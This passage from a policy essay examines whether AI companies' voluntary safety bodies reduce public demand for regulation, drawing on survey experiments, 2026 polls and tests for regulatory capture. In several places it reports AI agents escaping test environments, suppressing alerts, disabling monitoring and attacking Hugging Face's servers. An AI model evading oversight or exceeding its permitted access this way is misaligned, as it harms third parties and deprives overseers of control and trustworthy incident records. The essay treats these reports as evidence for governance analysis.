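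L depends on whether people think the measures work and whether they believe the company means them. An announcement can raise L without any change in conduct, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment to voluntary measures can create this illusion of change. When 16 AI companies made the same promises to the White House, voters had no easy way to tell which companies would keep them.

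In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), Dennis Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer tested how the credibility of corporate self-regulation affects public support for regulation. They surveyed 1,564 people in Switzerland during a referendum debate on whether to hold Swiss companies to human rights and environmental standards abroad. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

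This seems to conflict with the American experiments, in which modest programmes were enough, but the results are compatible if people can find modest promises credible. They may readily believe that companies will publish a report each year but doubt that the same companies will stop a profitable project.

A narrow majority of Swiss voters backed the proposal in the November 2020 referendum, but it failed because it didn't also win the required majority of cantons. Companies' voluntary efforts may have lost it some votes, but they didn't end the public's demand for a law.

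Kolcava also asked what happens when someone calls the promises false. His experiment, in late 2019, involved 2,112 Swiss citizens and covered retailers that were cutting plastic packaging and car importers that were promoting electric vehicles. Like frontier AI, both industries consist of a few large companies with a shared association. Some participants read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about the companies' voluntary work, including a promise by retailers to cut packaging by an amount equal to almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. A further group read the same text followed by an accusation of greenwashing.

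The accusation made people think the voluntary measures were less effective and made them less likely to accept that environmental protection and profit go together. But it had only a modest effect on their support for a law. People on the political right, whose earlier views it contradicted most, were more likely than others to want more regulation after reading it. The five groups averaged about 420 people each, so the experiment could have missed a small shift.

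If AI is similar, developers could reduce the pressure for a law by making a promise, and breaking it might not bring all of that pressure back. This is a guess from separate studies of different problems. It suggests that a journalist who exposes a broken promise may damage a company's reputation without doing much to help a bill pass.

Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, also tested what people want from cooperation between companies and the state. They showed 1,941 Swiss citizens pairs of policies on pesticides or on making finance less dependent on fossil fuels. Support rose when a policy involved outside groups in decisions, had strong monitoring and transparency, and provided for new legislation if voluntary action failed. The planned Standards Authority has no provision for such legislation, unlike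 Hassabis's earlier proposal.

People also held parliament somewhat less responsible for a policy's results when outside groups had helped design it. This gives politicians their own reason to like shared bodies, since they can take credit for acting and share the blame if something goes wrong.

When companies voluntarily adopt a practice, support for a law requiring it might sometimes increase. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) examines corporate adoption of politically contested practices, including cage-free eggs. A shopper who sees cage-free eggs in every supermarket could conclude that the industry has solved the problem, or that a law requiring them would be affordable. Similarly, AI companies that publish safety frameworks make it harder to argue that nobody could comply with a law requiring them.

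### The missing experiment on AI companies

There appears to be no experiment that tells people about an AI safety forum and then measures how much they want AI regulated by law, though one may exist. The closest study, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025.

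Each participant compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Randomizing these features lets researchers estimate how much each one changes people's choices.

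Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred proposals from governments to those from companies, but this preference was only about a quarter as large. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, participants overall had no clear preference between the two.

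If these effects are additive, the average participant would choose a safety rule written by technology firms over an innovation rule written by a government. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that private self-regulation may meet public resistance. But their results also suggest that many people may accept industry rules as long as the rules are about safety. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the scale.

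The experiment didn't test whether an existing voluntary programme makes people less supportive of legislation. To find out, researchers could randomly divide Americans into groups that all read about the risks of frontier AI. One group would read nothing else. The others would also be told either that six developers share safety information, that every large developer does so, or that outside auditors check what developers do. Everyone would then say whether they supported a particular bill, such as the FRONTIER Act, and have the chance to write to their representative, which takes more effort than ticking a box.

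Such a study would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for the bill from 60% in the first group to 55% in another. Researchers should also survey the same people again a month later, since an effect that fades within days won't stop a campaign. Legislators' staff would be harder to recruit, but their answers would be better evidence of what happens to bills.

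### What the polls of 2026 can and can't show

American polls in 2026 found wide support for government action on AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) covers a May survey. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers one that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published in October.

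| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 15–18 May, 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the government to address AI regulation? | Extremely 40%, very 37% |
| Fox News | Same | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, state governments 39% |
| Fox News | Same | Should rules put the public interest or innovation first? | Public interest 80%, innovation 19% |
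| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Published 8 October, US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Same | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 8 in 10 said extremely or very important |

In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, well below the 77% who told Fox News that the subject was urgent. The two results are compatible, because someone can think a subject urgent and still want Congress to take its time over the details.

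The answers on responsibility are the most relevant to shared bodies. More than half of voters gave a great deal of responsibility to both the industry (54%) and the federal government (51%), a gap that means little with a margin of error of three points. Many voters therefore evidently don't see self-regulation and law as alternatives, so a company that offers its forum as a replacement for a law is asking for more than these voters have agreed to.

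Trust in AI companies seems to matter less to public support for regulation than perceived risk does. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the link between trust in AI companies and views on strong regulation disappeared once the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, but people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. A forum that makes its members look trustworthy may therefore do little to reduce demand for a law unless people also come to think AI is safer. These are correlations, though, and people who already dislike regulation may play down the risks.

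None of the polls can isolate the effect of the companies' announcements. The AP-NORC results came out less than four weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down and nine days after the White House accord. But Americans had also heard about the attack on Hugging Face, and AI data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. If, hypothetically, the attack raised support for regulation by 10 points and the accord lowered it by 6, a poll would show a 4-point rise, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the accord had reassured no one or even caused alarm.

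The May and October polls don't show whether the accord changed opinion, because they asked different questions, one of registered voters and the other of all adults. Comparing people who have heard of the accord with those who haven't doesn't help much either, because people who follow AI news closely probably differed from everyone else before the companies signed it. Pollsters could do better by interviewing people every day and comparing those they reached just before a surprise announcement with those they reached just after it. That comparison would still fail if an incident happened in the same week.

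### Investors, customers and recruits

Developers care about the opinions of investors as well as those of voters and officials. As Karpf pointed out, Anthropic was preparing in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Investors want growth, but they also want to avoid lawsuits, sudden bans and an accident at another company that turns the public against the whole industry. A shared safety body offers some protection against these risks at little cost. Investors might even welcome a joint limit on the pace of development, because each developer spends heavily on computing power to keep up with the others.

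A company's promise to stop work unilaterally is harder to justify to investors. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause the same year it was preparing its share sale, though the timing can't show whether investors influenced the decision.

American law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. These disclosures are therefore worth comparing with the company's public promises. If the company warns that a safety commitment could delay a product, it at least admits that keeping the commitment might cost money. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so one such warning shouldn't count for much.

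Business customers probably pay more attention to safety work than ordinary consumers do. Malhotra cites evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and don't care much about corporate responsibility. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system has to answer to its own regulators, and its purchasing department can keep the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on file. But the certificate only covers how the supplier manages its work, so it doesn't show how safe a particular model is.

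Customers also worry most about harm to themselves, such as leaked records or a service that suddenly stops. They would bear only a small part of the damage from a biological weapon. Developers therefore have a stronger commercial reason to cooperate on security than to agree on when to hold back a model.

Engineers are harder to impress with an announcement because they can ask friends inside the company whether it is true. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned and complained publicly that safety had come second to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. One move doesn't show how most researchers choose an employer, and pay and computing power also matter. Still, a company that needs such people has some reason to do safety work as well as announce it. Employees who own shares have less reason to speak up before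 their company first sells shares to the public.

### Warnings as a cost and as an advertisement

One argument that developers' warnings of an AI catastrophe are sincere is that they hurt the company, so a company interested only in its image would seem better off keeping quiet. The warnings may drive away nervous customers, and officials who want to restrict a model can quote its maker. If the model later causes harm, a victim's lawyer can use the warning to argue that the company foresaw the danger, which is often central to a negligence claim.

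Sceptics reply that a warning about a product's power also advertises it. An investor who reads that a company's next model might be able to take over the internet may well conclude that it could also do a lot of profitable office work. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. It released the full model that November, and GPT-2 is weak by today's standards.

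Both arguments can be right, because the same warning can frighten voters and attract investors. But surveys find that people who think AI is riskier want more regulation, so warnings seem a poor way to prevent a law. In Kolcava's formula, a warning raises P, the benefit people expect from a new rule.

The effect could change if the company announces a safety body along with the warning. The warning raises demand for a law and the new body lowers it, so the company might face no more pressure than before, while investors have learned how powerful its models are. Researchers could test this by giving some people only the warning and others both the warning and the announcement.

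The incidents of 2026 have made such warnings harder to dismiss as salesmanship. In 2019 outsiders had only OpenAI's word that GPT-2 was dangerous, but in 2026 Hugging Face discovered for itself what a swarm of OpenAI's agents could do.

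## How to tell governance from reputation management

Outsiders can't examine what a safety forum has done in the way Hugging Face could examine its own servers to find out what OpenAI's agents had done. They therefore tend to judge the forum by who pays for it and who benefits. Scholars of regulatory capture have long had the same problem, and some have tried to work out what would count as proof.

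### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They propose a three-part standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest at stake, clearly enough that others could show the definition to be wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry intended this and did something that plausibly caused a good part of the change.

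Motive alone doesn't meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss write that if a son argued bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered, detectives might suspect the son, but the argument would hardly be grounds to convict him. Their historical example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while gradually adopting the railroads' point of view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it only shows what one interested lawyer predicted. The anonymous remark about new institutions from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum is limited in the same way.

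A seat on a committee shows only that a company had an opportunity to influence its work. A Microsoft employee edited both the international standard on managing AI and JTC 21's work on the same subject, yet JTC 21 refused to adopt the international text unchanged. Someone who had only counted seats and editors would probably have predicted that JTC 21 would adopt it.

A company's agreement with a law is no better as evidence. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's point that any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which mostly required what Anthropic already did. It may have supported the bill because compliance would cost it little or because it thought the policy was good, and we can't tell which from its support alone.

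The cuts to SB 53 come closer to meeting the standard. Suppose the public interest is for officials to learn about dangerous AI incidents before anyone is hurt. Legislators moved the bill away from that interest when they narrowed the definition of a reportable incident to address opponents' concerns, but the Assembly committee's analysis doesn't tie the change to a particular organisation. The trade associations could also argue that the narrower definition serves the public better, because too many reports about harmless events would make the serious ones harder to spot. An accuser would have to rebut that argument before the rest of the evidence mattered.

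Even a successful accusation would show only what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which companies reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the rules were abolished or replaced entirely. The reduced SB 53 still gives California officials information that companies could otherwise have withheld.

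The cuts would also be an example of corrosive capture, in which companies make rules looser or cheaper to follow instead of using them to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss name federal preemption as one tool for this. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federally chartered banks. A federal AI bill isn't capture just because it overrides state rules, but this history is a good reason to look closely at who asked for the preemption clause.

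The standard probably misses some real cases, as Carpenter and Moss accept. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that they admit probably no case satisfies it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, comes closest, but even there they find the proof incomplete. Doole, Stephens and Bertram, who write about environmental regulation, define capture much more broadly, as the quest for excessive influence, so failed attempts count too. Their definition is more useful for preventing capture than for establishing that it happened.

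Neither definition covers a body that only manages reputations. If a forum's announcements don't change regulation, no capture has occurred, but the forum may still have misled the public about how safe its members are.

### Six tests for a shared safety body

An outsider can apply the following tests without proving anyone's motives. Each covers a different way a body could matter, so combining them into a single score would hide most of what they show.

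One test of whether a body governs its members is whether it has led at least one of them to delay a product, spend a substantial sum or give up a profitable activity. The evidence would be a dated decision and the company's reasons for it. The principles that King Charles unveiled on 4 December 2026 clearly fail this test. *King Charles unveiling 'human-centered' AI principles with tech giants* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped develop them. One of the ten principles is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, which a developer can accept without changing anything it does.

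A body passes the test of detection and punishment only if someone other than the offender can discover a breach and the offender then loses something. Evaluators need a record of breaches as well as penalties, because a body that has never punished anyone may have obedient members or may not be looking for breaches.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows the kind of consequence that shared bodies lack. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI had become a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum has published no penalty for the attack.

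A body is independent if the companies it oversees can't cut off its funds, outvote the outsiders on its board or stop it from publishing a finding. It needs all three protections, because a company that controls its funding, board votes or publications can make the other two protections much less effective. Its bylaws, funding contracts and publication terms provide the evidence. In Hassabis's July proposal for a standards body, as TechCentral describes it, independent experts would hold a majority on the board, but the AI laboratories would supply the money. The proposed body would therefore meet the voting condition, but it could still fail the funding condition if a developer could withhold its payment after a bad result.

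Companies pass the lobbying test if they ask officials in private for what they endorse in public. The test also covers lobbying by trade associations they fund, unless a company has openly dissented from its association's position. Letters to officials, draft bills and meeting records would show whether private requests match public positions. A forum that never lobbies shouldn't pass automatically, since its members may lobby against the practices it recommends.

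Judging whether a body made a difference requires an estimate of what its members would have done without it. In an invented example, members fixed 10 serious flaws a month before they joined and 16 afterwards, while similar companies outside went from 8 to 13. The members improved by 6 and the outsiders by 5, so the body accounts for about 1 of the 6. A body passes this test if the difference is clearly above zero. When researchers made this kind of comparison for Responsible Care, its falling emissions looked less impressive. Where there are too few companies for statistics, the best substitute is an internal document in which a company gives the body's guidance as its reason for changing a practice.

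A body passes the last test if it or its members support a legal minimum that covers its central practices and don't cite the body as a reason to delay legislation. Testimony and positions on bills are good evidence, but timing isn't. CNN (2023) reported that the Frontier Model Forum launched before an expected push that autumn by American and European lawmakers to write binding rules. Companies hoping to forestall a law might choose that moment, but so might companies that expected a law and wanted workable tests ready for it.

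### Applying the tests

In the table, "unknown" means that public evidence is missing or the founders have not yet decided. JTC 21's members are national standards bodies, so its cost entry concerns the companies that will follow its standards.

| Test | Frontier Model Forum | JTC 21 | Seoul commitments | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to members | Fail so far: modest dues and no known product delay | Pass on quality management: companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001 still have changes to make | Partial: a framework is cheap, and each company decides when it would hold back a model | Unknown: no rules yet |
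| Detection and punishment | Fail: no published penalty | Not yet: public authorities enforce the first high-risk duties from December 2027 | Fail: a missing framework is easy to spot but carries no penalty | Unknown: sanctions undecided |
| Independence | Fail: six companies pay the dues and hold every vote | Partial: national bodies vote, but employers pay many experts and working papers stay private | Fail: each company sets its own thresholds | Unknown: board and funding undecided |
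| Public statements match lobbying | Forum says it does not lobby; members' record is mixed | Unknown: confidentiality rules hide who asked for what | Unknown for most signatories | Unknown: founders first sought a federal supervisor, then planned to go ahead without one |
| Difference made | Unknown: no figures on shared warnings | Unknown for conduct until the duties start | Partial: several frameworks appeared just before the deadline, but Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs | Unknown: no work to measure yet |
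| Support for a legal minimum | Unknown: the Forum avoids advocating specific measures | Pass: its standards support a statute | Mixed: signatories have taken opposite sides on bills | Unknown: no link to a law in the current plan |

JTC 21 passes the tests more because of the AI Act than because of the committee itself. Without the Act, it would look much like SC 42, the international committee, whose standards companies are free to ignore.

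The Authority's founders could fill in much of its column in the table by publishing bylaws and a budget. Stan reports that their working group had considered several well-known figures for chief executive. Appointing a respected figure would improve the Authority's image at once, but it shouldn't change any entry in the table unless the chief executive can also publish findings and penalise the founders.

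### Does the Forum change what its members do?

The hardest entry to settle is whether the Frontier Model Forum affects its members' conduct, because the answer depends on warnings that members send each other privately under their 2025 agreement, and on what would have happened without those warnings. The other entries in its column mostly depend on public documents.

A warning is evidence of governance only if it reaches another developer in time, contains something that developer didn't know, and leads it to change a safeguard sooner than it otherwise would have. In an invented example, members send 200 warnings in a year. Half contain new information, 40 of those lead to a change, and the recipients would have made 30 of the changes within days anyway, so the agreement accounts for 10. Those 10 could still matter a lot if one of them stopped a thief from copying a model's weights.

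The Forum's February 2026 update is evidence for the first step and perhaps for a later one, but it gives no numbers, and the Forum has an interest in a favourable account. Dated events are a better test. According to the Associated Press's account of the California lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Any developer that uses its own agents would want to know this before the public did. If a log showed that the other five members heard of it through the Forum in September and checked their own systems, the Forum could credibly claim to have made a difference. The agreement failed in an important case if they first learned of it from the news.

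Members' reasons to share also depend on the kind of information. When criminals find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, every member gains from an early warning and nobody looks bad. Sharing is riskier for a company whose own agent has escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, before the attack, that its agents were escaping their test environment. A memo describing those signs would have helped competitors, but it would also have given Bonta proof that OpenAI knew, so a cautious lawyer might well have advised against sending it.

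This gives the Forum a legitimate reason to request legal protection, although the same protection could hide a company's negligence from its victims. The Forum's agreement probably does improve its members' defences against outside attackers, because sharing takes little effort and everyone benefits. That judgement is based on the companies' incentives, since the results are secret. There is no good public evidence that the Forum restrains what its members build or release, and their incentives there work against restraint.

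The Forum could strengthen its case without helping attackers by publishing how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, how many concerned a member's own failures, and how many led another company to change something. If few warnings concerned a member's own failures, that would support the suspicion that members share only what is comfortable.

### Mistakes in both directions

Asking what a company gave up is the easiest test to misuse. An engineer may need only an hour to warn competitors about a vulnerability, and the warning could still protect five other companies and their customers. The test is more useful for promises of restraint, which there is reason to doubt when a company hasn't yet shown that it would give anything up.

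An expensive measure can be self-serving. Carpenter and Moss discuss economist Kip Viscusi's 1992 argument about federal limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Large firms stopped pressing for changes once they had paid to comply, and Viscusi presumed they stopped because the cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules can last for other reasons, including inertia and broad public support. They want more evidence before calling this regulatory capture, which seems right, but Viscusi's explanation is still worth checking whenever established companies welcome a costly rule.

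The planned Authority could create a similar advantage for its members. Hassabis told Axios, in remarks quoted by TechCentral, that having one's models tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That prestige could have a real benefit if it persuaded reluctant developers to submit their models. But prestige is worth more when few companies have it, so the existing holders would have a reason to keep newcomers waiting. Outsiders could check for this by comparing the body's review times and fees for founders and newcomers.

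The test on lobbying can also mislead. A company that opposes all regulation passes as long as it says the same in public and in private. A company may also appear to fail because it honestly changed its mind. OpenAI might, for example, if someone compared the paper it gave European officials in 2022 with Altman's 2023 testimony and ignored the dates.

It makes sense to demand more proof from a body that wants more power, because the damage from misjudging it depends on what it is allowed to do. Legislators who wrongly dismiss a forum that only passes on warnings may discourage a useful exchange that takes little effort. But if they wrongly trust a body and let its certificates protect developers from lawsuits, victims may lose their claims, and Congress would have to act again to restore them. The Forum needs to show very little to justify a mailing list, but the Authority should have to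 show that it is independent and willing to punish its founders before any law relies on the auditors it certifies.

### Records that would settle most disputes

Companies, standards bodies and governments already keep much of the evidence these tests need, or could start keeping it at little expense.

| Record | What it should include | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and drafts | Each proposed change, the reasons for it and the proposer's employer | Whether a company's request changed a rule |
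| Votes | How each member or national body voted, and on which text | Whether outsiders ever win against the companies |
| Budgets | What each funder pays, on what conditions, and any staff on loan | Whether one member can threaten the body's income |
| Comment files | Letters, draft clauses and meeting notes sent to officials, including by associations | Whether private requests match public statements |
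| Incident counts | Number, severity, how somebody discovered each one, and how much the systems were running | Whether conduct has become safer |

Minutes are the most sensitive of these records. An engineer may not admit that a test is flawed if her competitors' customers will read the admission the next day. Publishing the minutes after a year or so, or naming employers but not individuals, would address much of this concern. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell what the drafters left out. For example, King Charles's principles emerged from confidential discussions, so outsiders don't know whether a company rejected something stricter in an earlier version.

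Incident counts are probably the most valuable and the easiest to misread. OpenAI's answer to the 80 incidents alleged in California's lawsuit, according to CBS News, was that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Eighty sounds like a lot, but the number means little without knowing how much the agents were running. If one developer had 80 incidents in 10 million runs and another had 10 in 500,000, the first would have 8 per million and the second 20, so the company with fewer incidents would have the worse record. (The numbers of runs are invented, as is the second company.)

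A developer that monitors its systems more closely will find more incidents, so its count may rise even in a year when its systems become safer. A company whose agents can switch off the monitoring may report a reassuringly low count. Developers should therefore describe how they searched when they report counts, and let an outside evaluator check a sample of the logs.

Records can show who asked for a policy, but they can't settle whether it serves the public interest. Two people could read the same minutes, agree on who asked for a narrower reporting duty, and still disagree about whether it spares officials useless paperwork or hides early warnings from them.

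Under the White House accord, CNA reports, the six companies agreed to announce by 31 December 2026 a process for internal controls meant to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Such controls would routinely produce incident data. Outsiders could begin to compare developers if the companies published this data in a common format, but the milestones the White House announced don't include publishing it.
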